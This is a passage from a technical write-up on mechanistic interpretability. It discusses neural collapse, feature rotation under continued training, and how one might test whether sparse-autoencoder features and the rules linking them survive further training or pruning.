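"Neural collapse" is a more exact regularity. Late in the training of a classifier, the last-layer activations for each class gather around one point, and these points form a regular simplex (a triangle for three classes, a tetrahedron for four). As with the triangle of classes in the evidence task, the interference in any class score then depends only on that score's own strength and the total over all classes, so training has in effect produced a simple closure for that layer.

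*On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) found that the simplex also forms under adversarial training, for both clean and attacked images. It was much less pronounced under other robust training methods that fitted the data equally well. Attacks destroyed the pattern in ordinary networks. So an analyst cannot assume that this regularity will survive a change of training method, although it can.

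### Testing whether a closure survives further training

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) studies how a network loses old abilities when it learns a new task, and describes the damage as rotation and scaling of feature directions. Refitting a feature's readout repairs the damage if the feature keeps a dimension to itself and only the readout has become misaligned, but later layers cannot recover what a feature loses when its direction turns towards another feature's.

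The same distinction applies to closure. Suppose an analyst tracks a feature of strength $a$ and discards an independent feature of strength $b$. Both strengths have mean zero and the same variance. Before further training, the next layer reads $a$, which the analyst's rule predicts exactly.

| After further training | Next layer reads | Variance unexplained by the old rule | After refitting its coefficient |
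|---|---|---|---|
| The tracked direction shrinks | $0.6a$ | 44% | 0% |
| The tracked direction turns towards the discarded one, and the readout follows it | $a+0.6b$ | 26% | 26% |

The old rule does worse in the first row, but only the second row requires a new variable.

How much a feature moves depends on the new task. In Masip and colleagues' simplified model, a feature that is never active in the new task receives no gradient, so it changes only if weight decay shrinks it. Updates are largest for features that the old and new tasks use in conflicting ways. A closure might therefore survive training on an unrelated task better than training that reverses a behaviour.

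Most existing evidence is about whether a list of features survives further training, rather than whether the rule connecting those features does. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) cites earlier work in which SAEs trained on a base language model transferred well to its instruction-tuned version. SAEs transfer less well over longer stretches of training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that an SAE trained on the final checkpoint of Pythia-160M failed on early ones, and that a shared list of features worked across training only when each checkpoint had its own encoder and decoder.

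*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used a similar method on Pythia-1B and found that some features persisted while others appeared or faded. Detectors for grammatical groups replaced detectors for particular words, even after accuracy had stopped improving. A classifier trained to read information from activations can also lose accuracy after later updates, according to *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026).

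*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) offers a template for a stricter test. The researchers removed weights from two language models and kept the original SAEs fixed. Removing half of Gemma 3 1B's weights with a careful method raised the variance the SAEs left unexplained only from 0.011 to 0.024. Removing half of Gemma 2 2B's weights, chosen by size alone, raised it from 0.267 to 0.533.

To test closure, an analyst would freeze both the variables and the rule, train the network further, and measure how well the old description predicts the next layer's features. The analyst should compare this result with that of a description fitted to the new network. If the old variables did nearly as well after the analyst refitted a few coefficients, the closure would have survived in the way turbulence closures survive a change of flow. If they did much worse, the new network would need different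 variables.

The test would also have to include new attacks, because a perturbation that was harmless before training may have become harmful, and an average over ordinary inputs would not reveal this. The analyst would need to search again for the most damaging change to the discarded part and compare its effect with the old limit.

Gorton and Lewis trained new models, so their results compare two training methods and don't show how a single network changes. To see whether a network's features shrink, rotate or disappear, one could take an autoencoder trained in the ordinary way, continue training it on adversarial inputs, and track the length and overlaps of each feature direction. Toy models would be an easy place to start, because their features are known.
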